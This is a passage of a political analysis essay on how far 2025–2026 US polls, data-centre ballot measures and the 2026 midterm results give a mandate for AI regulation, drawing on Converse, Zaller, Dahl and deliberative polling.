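| Bryson Gillette | Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | Support for different approaches to advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters for slow, heavily regulated development; just under two-thirds for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Yes |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | Dec 12–15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly | No |
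| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23, 2026; US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | No |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% not enough, 13% enough | No |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent | No |
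| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation | Yes |

The campaigners' results are close to those of other pollsters, so bias probably doesn't explain the majorities, though it may have affected the details. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire told people that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or weeks, which might have made them more likely to support a pause. The AI Policy Institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for any differences between these people and other voters.

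People in other countries give similar answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which sells advice on AI, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the same time, and 70% thought regulation was needed. Confidence in governments varies much more. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans.

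In the British survey, 88% of respondents also thought it important for the government or regulators to have something close to an emergency power: the ability to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. This is good evidence that people want such a power, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence of harm should be or who should judge it.

### Weak opinions

People often answer questions they have hardly thought about. In the late 1970s, researchers in Cincinnati asked residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

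The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He studied surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed their answers, with so little pattern, that he concluded most of them had no real opinion and were in effect answering at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which people with steady views could read differently each time. For polls on AI, Converse's explanation implies that people need to learn more before their answers mean much, while Achen's implies that pollsters need to write better questions.

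John Zaller offered a third explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people hold many half-formed and conflicting ideas about an issue, mostly picked up from politicians and the media, and answer pollsters from whichever ideas come to mind first. Their answers are sincere but not settled judgements. Someone who has just read about a cyberattack may want strict rules, but might have answered differently the day after a chatbot helped with a tax return.

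In the Quinnipiac University survey, 53% of adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. The Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge in its survey, and just under half correctly judged whether current AI can deceive humans. However, the people who scored best on that test were also the most likely to support strong regulation, so ignorance can't be the main reason for the majorities in favor of regulation.

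Zaller also expected people to follow their own party's leaders once the parties disagree. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows a similar pattern in trust in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Support for regulation is still high in both parties, but it might fall in one of them if that party's leaders made opposing regulation a test of loyalty.

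### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 people clearly shows how wording affects support for a policy. The policy was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore both truthfully cite the survey in their favor.

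The same thing happened with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, but 38% supported an identically worded ban when the alternative came with AI safeguards and job protections. The institute concludes that people mostly dislike the unregulated option, which seems right.

Mandatory standards beat both no regulation and a ban, so the survey is decent evidence that most voters prefer a middle course. But "standards" here meant guardrails against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons. Few people would oppose such guardrails in the abstract, and the survey gave no information about what they would cost or which products they would delay.

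### Agreement that something be done

People who agree on regulation don't agree on who should do it. In December 2025, Balara reported, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. So when the executive branch began deciding which models companies could release the following summer, it took on a job that about one voter in nine had wanted the president to do. (The question allowed only one answer, so it doesn't follow that the rest would have opposed a presidential order in a crisis.)

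People choose more than one regulator when a poll allows it. In May 2026, 54% thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% thought the federal government should, and 39% thought state governments should. Voters were also almost evenly divided over whether the United States should coordinate its rules with other countries, with most Democrats in favour and most Republicans against. A treaty on AI would therefore have a much weaker claim to public support than a domestic law.

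There is just as little agreement about what the rules should be. Bryson Gillette found that the three most popular approaches overall were slow and heavily regulated development, regulation like that for medicines, and regulation like that for software. A company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, but it can release most software without approval. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% of these workers supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

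People may also want AI regulated while doubting that the government can do it well, just as someone can want better policing and distrust the police. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. So a poll showing support for regulation is weak evidence that people support giving broad powers to whoever is in office.

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll as a remedy for weak opinions. Researchers survey a random sample, then invite the participants to study and discuss the issue for a day or a weekend. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again in private. Participants don't have to agree on joint recommendations, as they do in most other mini-publics, so they face less pressure to go along with the group.

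In the best-known American example, Texas power companies held eight deliberative polls of their customers between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% during a poll, and the companies and regulators used the results in their plans. Texas later became the leading American state for wind power, though much of that was due to cheap land, strong winds and a 1999 state law.

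The Texas polls asked people what they would pay, which ordinary polls on AI rarely do. A deliberative poll on emergency powers could ask whether the Commerce Secretary should be able to stop a model for 45 days on evidence that only officials have seen, or how likely a disaster would have to be to justify stopping it. Participants would hear a developer explain what customers would lose and a security expert explain what an attacker could do. Their answers would be much more useful to someone drafting a bill than another poll finding that 80% favour caution.

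A deliberative poll has the same weakness as any mini-public, which is that its participants are no longer typical of the public once they have learned about the issue. It estimates what everyone would think under good conditions, which most voters will never have. A legislator who follows the result may still have to persuade constituents who disagree.

### The November 2026 midterms

An election gives more authority than a survey because votes are binding and voters know it. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot contests on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that opponents of development won all but one of these contests. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

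Of the 40 measures, voters approved 27, including five complete bans on data centres, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. They rejected the other 13, which would have helped or endorsed data centres. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding, so they changed no rules.

Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes to restrict data centres.

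Nationally, CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what drove people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These findings are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the main reason.

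Other surveys also suggest that AI was a low priority. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes much of the result to exhaustion with President Trump.

### A vote on a data centre

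People can vote against a local data centre for reasons unrelated to frontier models. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of those who opposed one cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The pollsters offered only those three reasons, so the poll can't show how many people were also worried about AI itself. Some probably were. Persily thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and one of Buchanan's focus groups described them as "soulless".

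Even so, a person's answers to the two questions can easily differ. Someone who lives next to a proposed site may oppose it because of the noise but be happy for the same company to build it in another state. Someone else may want strict limits on dangerous models and still welcome the construction jobs.

The local votes could still slow AI down more than any law on frontier models has. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) estimates that almost two-thirds of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. Texas accounts for much of this, because Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race there after promising to keep a moratorium on construction until the state passes new rules. If these delays happen, concerns about water and electricity bills will have limited AI developers' computing power without any public decision about how dangerous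 their models are.

### Did Democrats win a mandate on AI?

In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (2026), Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, argues that a majority of voters took a stand against the technology industry and chose candidates who promised controls on AI. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who negotiated the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar argument in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). She cites the ballot measures and the exit polls, and considers it "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won".

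Many of them won, but so did Democrats of almost every kind. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects strong AI legislation to follow, but doesn't think AI decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a coalition united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, was wary of treating some of the opposition to data centres as a national mandate.

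An election winner could claim a mandate on many issues besides AI. *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a poll by the progressive group Navigator Research, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose between a progressive and a conservative position on 17 issues. More regulation of AI won by 48 points, but the progressive side also won on health care, tariffs, the war with Iran and the release of files on Jeffrey Epstein. Navigator wrote both positions, so the results partly reflect how attractive it made each one sound.

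The evidence for a mandate is better on the narrow question of whether to block state AI laws. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of voters, and only 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Democratic groups ran advertisements against House Republicans who had voted in 2025 to block these laws, and Curi reports that challengers then beat Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Voters in these races had heard about a specific policy on which the candidates had taken opposite sides, but it's hard to know whether the advertisements changed the results in a year when Republicans were losing nearly everywhere.

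That claim would fit poorly with the FRONTIER Act's original limits on state laws, but it fits better with Trahan's later proposal to let states keep more protective laws.

### Dahl's case against mandates

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that presidents have no good basis for claiming that voters endorsed their policies. A ballot records which candidate a person chose but not why. After Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election with just under 51% of the vote, his supporters claimed a mandate for his programme, although surveys suggested that many people had mainly wanted to get rid of Jimmy Carter. The 2026 result looks similar, since many people seem to have voted mainly against Trump.

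A small example shows that the problem is logical as well as practical. Suppose five people each vote for whichever party they agree with on more issues:

| Voter | AI | Health care | Tariffs | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party A | Party A | Party B | Party A |
| 2 | Party A | Party B | Party A | Party A |
| 3 | Party B | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| 4 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |
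| 5 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |

Party A can win an election by three votes to two even though, on each issue, a different three of the five voters prefer Party B. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It probably didn't happen with AI in 2026, since polls show that most people want more regulation. But then the evidence for a mandate comes mainly from the polls, and the election adds little to it.

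Dahl also worried that if a president alone can claim to speak for the whole nation, members of Congress who disagree seem to be defying the people. He thought no elected leader had a special right to say what an election meant. On AI, Trump could claim a mandate from the 2024 election for light regulation, and Congress could claim one from the 2026 elections for strict rules. By Dahl's reasoning, neither claim overrides the other, so the two sides have to bargain, as the constitution would make them do anyway.

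Patricia Conley replied to Dahl in *Presidential Mandates* (2001) by treating a mandate as a political judgement. Presidents claim one when they think the public would back them in a fight with Congress, and they can be wrong. In another reply, *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson found that after a few surprising elections, including those of 1980 and 1994, members of Congress changed how they voted because they believed the public had sent a message, but drifted back after some months. If 2026 turns out to be such an election, supporters of AI rules may have less time to pass them than their majorities suggest.

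These replies explain how mandates work without showing that mandates give anyone authority. A better defence is that parties make promises so that voters can hold them to account. A voter who dislikes one promise still knows that it comes with the party. In Britain, the unelected House of Lords by convention doesn't block a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which is far more specific than anything American voters endorsed in 2026. Labour won a large majority of seats, though with only about a third of the votes. More than two years later the government still hadn't introduced a bill to do this, so even a clear mandate may not produce a law.

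### What majority support can authorise

Steady majority support permits a legislature to act. Representatives don't need to wait for a referendum or prove that AI decided the last election before passing a law on frontier models, because they have their own authority and good evidence that the public supports regulation. Support is broadest for modest measures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported requiring safety tests before release.

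Public support for AI regulation also creates obligations, though weaker ones. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. A member of Congress may therefore vote against a popular bill. But when 74% of adults think the government is doing too little, Congress at least owes the public a debate and a recorded vote, or an explanation for not holding them, because voters can't judge how their representatives handled a bill that is left in committee indefinitely.

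A majority in a poll or election doesn't oblige Congress to adopt a particular text. Trahan announced on December 1 that she was updating the FRONTIER Act, partly to cover AI that improves itself and to let the government pause models when a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk. These changes may be good, but voters hadn't seen them on November 3 and so couldn't have voted for them.

An emergency order is more specific still. In a poll that finished fieldwork on June 11, the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The next day, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models. The poll wouldn't support an official's claim that 86% of the public had asked for this, because the question didn't specify who would control the switch, what evidence they would need or how long a model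 would stay off. Someone could want an off switch and still think that officials had used it on the wrong model.

More polling wouldn't give officials a mandate to regulate AI. Whether a model is dangerous is a question of fact, and a majority that hasn't seen the test results can't answer it. The company and its customers are also entitled to reasons and a hearing, even if they are unpopular. Poll respondents can't withdraw an official's power or question how it was used, so an official who acts on a poll answers to nobody for it. Even when an order is popular, officials need a law that gives them the power to issue it, evidence that the case falls under that law, and someone who can overrule them.

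### Is regulation imposed by an elite?

Organisations with very different interests have found majorities for caution or regulation among both Republicans and Democrats, and the majority in the Quinnipiac University poll grew from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. People answering at random, as Converse thought many do, wouldn't produce such lopsided results so regularly. The polls are strong evidence against the claim, sometimes made by opponents of AI rules, that the rules are the project of a small group of wealthy donors, academics and officials. If anything, the resistance has come from elites. Leading the Future, a political network backed by prominent investors and a co-founder of OpenAI, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025.

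The public's fears about AI came partly from elites, including AI executives who warn about their own products, and a sceptic could object on these grounds, following Zaller. But people get most of their political ideas from elites, including their support for free markets. The public also heard the opposing case from the White House and much of the industry, which spent two years arguing that rules would give China the lead. The December Fox poll included that argument in its question, and only about a fifth of voters chose speed.

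Public support is a stronger mandate for regulating AI in general than for any particular rule. Standards written by industry experts in a closed committee, or a framework that only large companies can understand, may still be the work of an elite even if most people wanted the government to act. People who asked for regulation have good reason to object if they can't see the rules.
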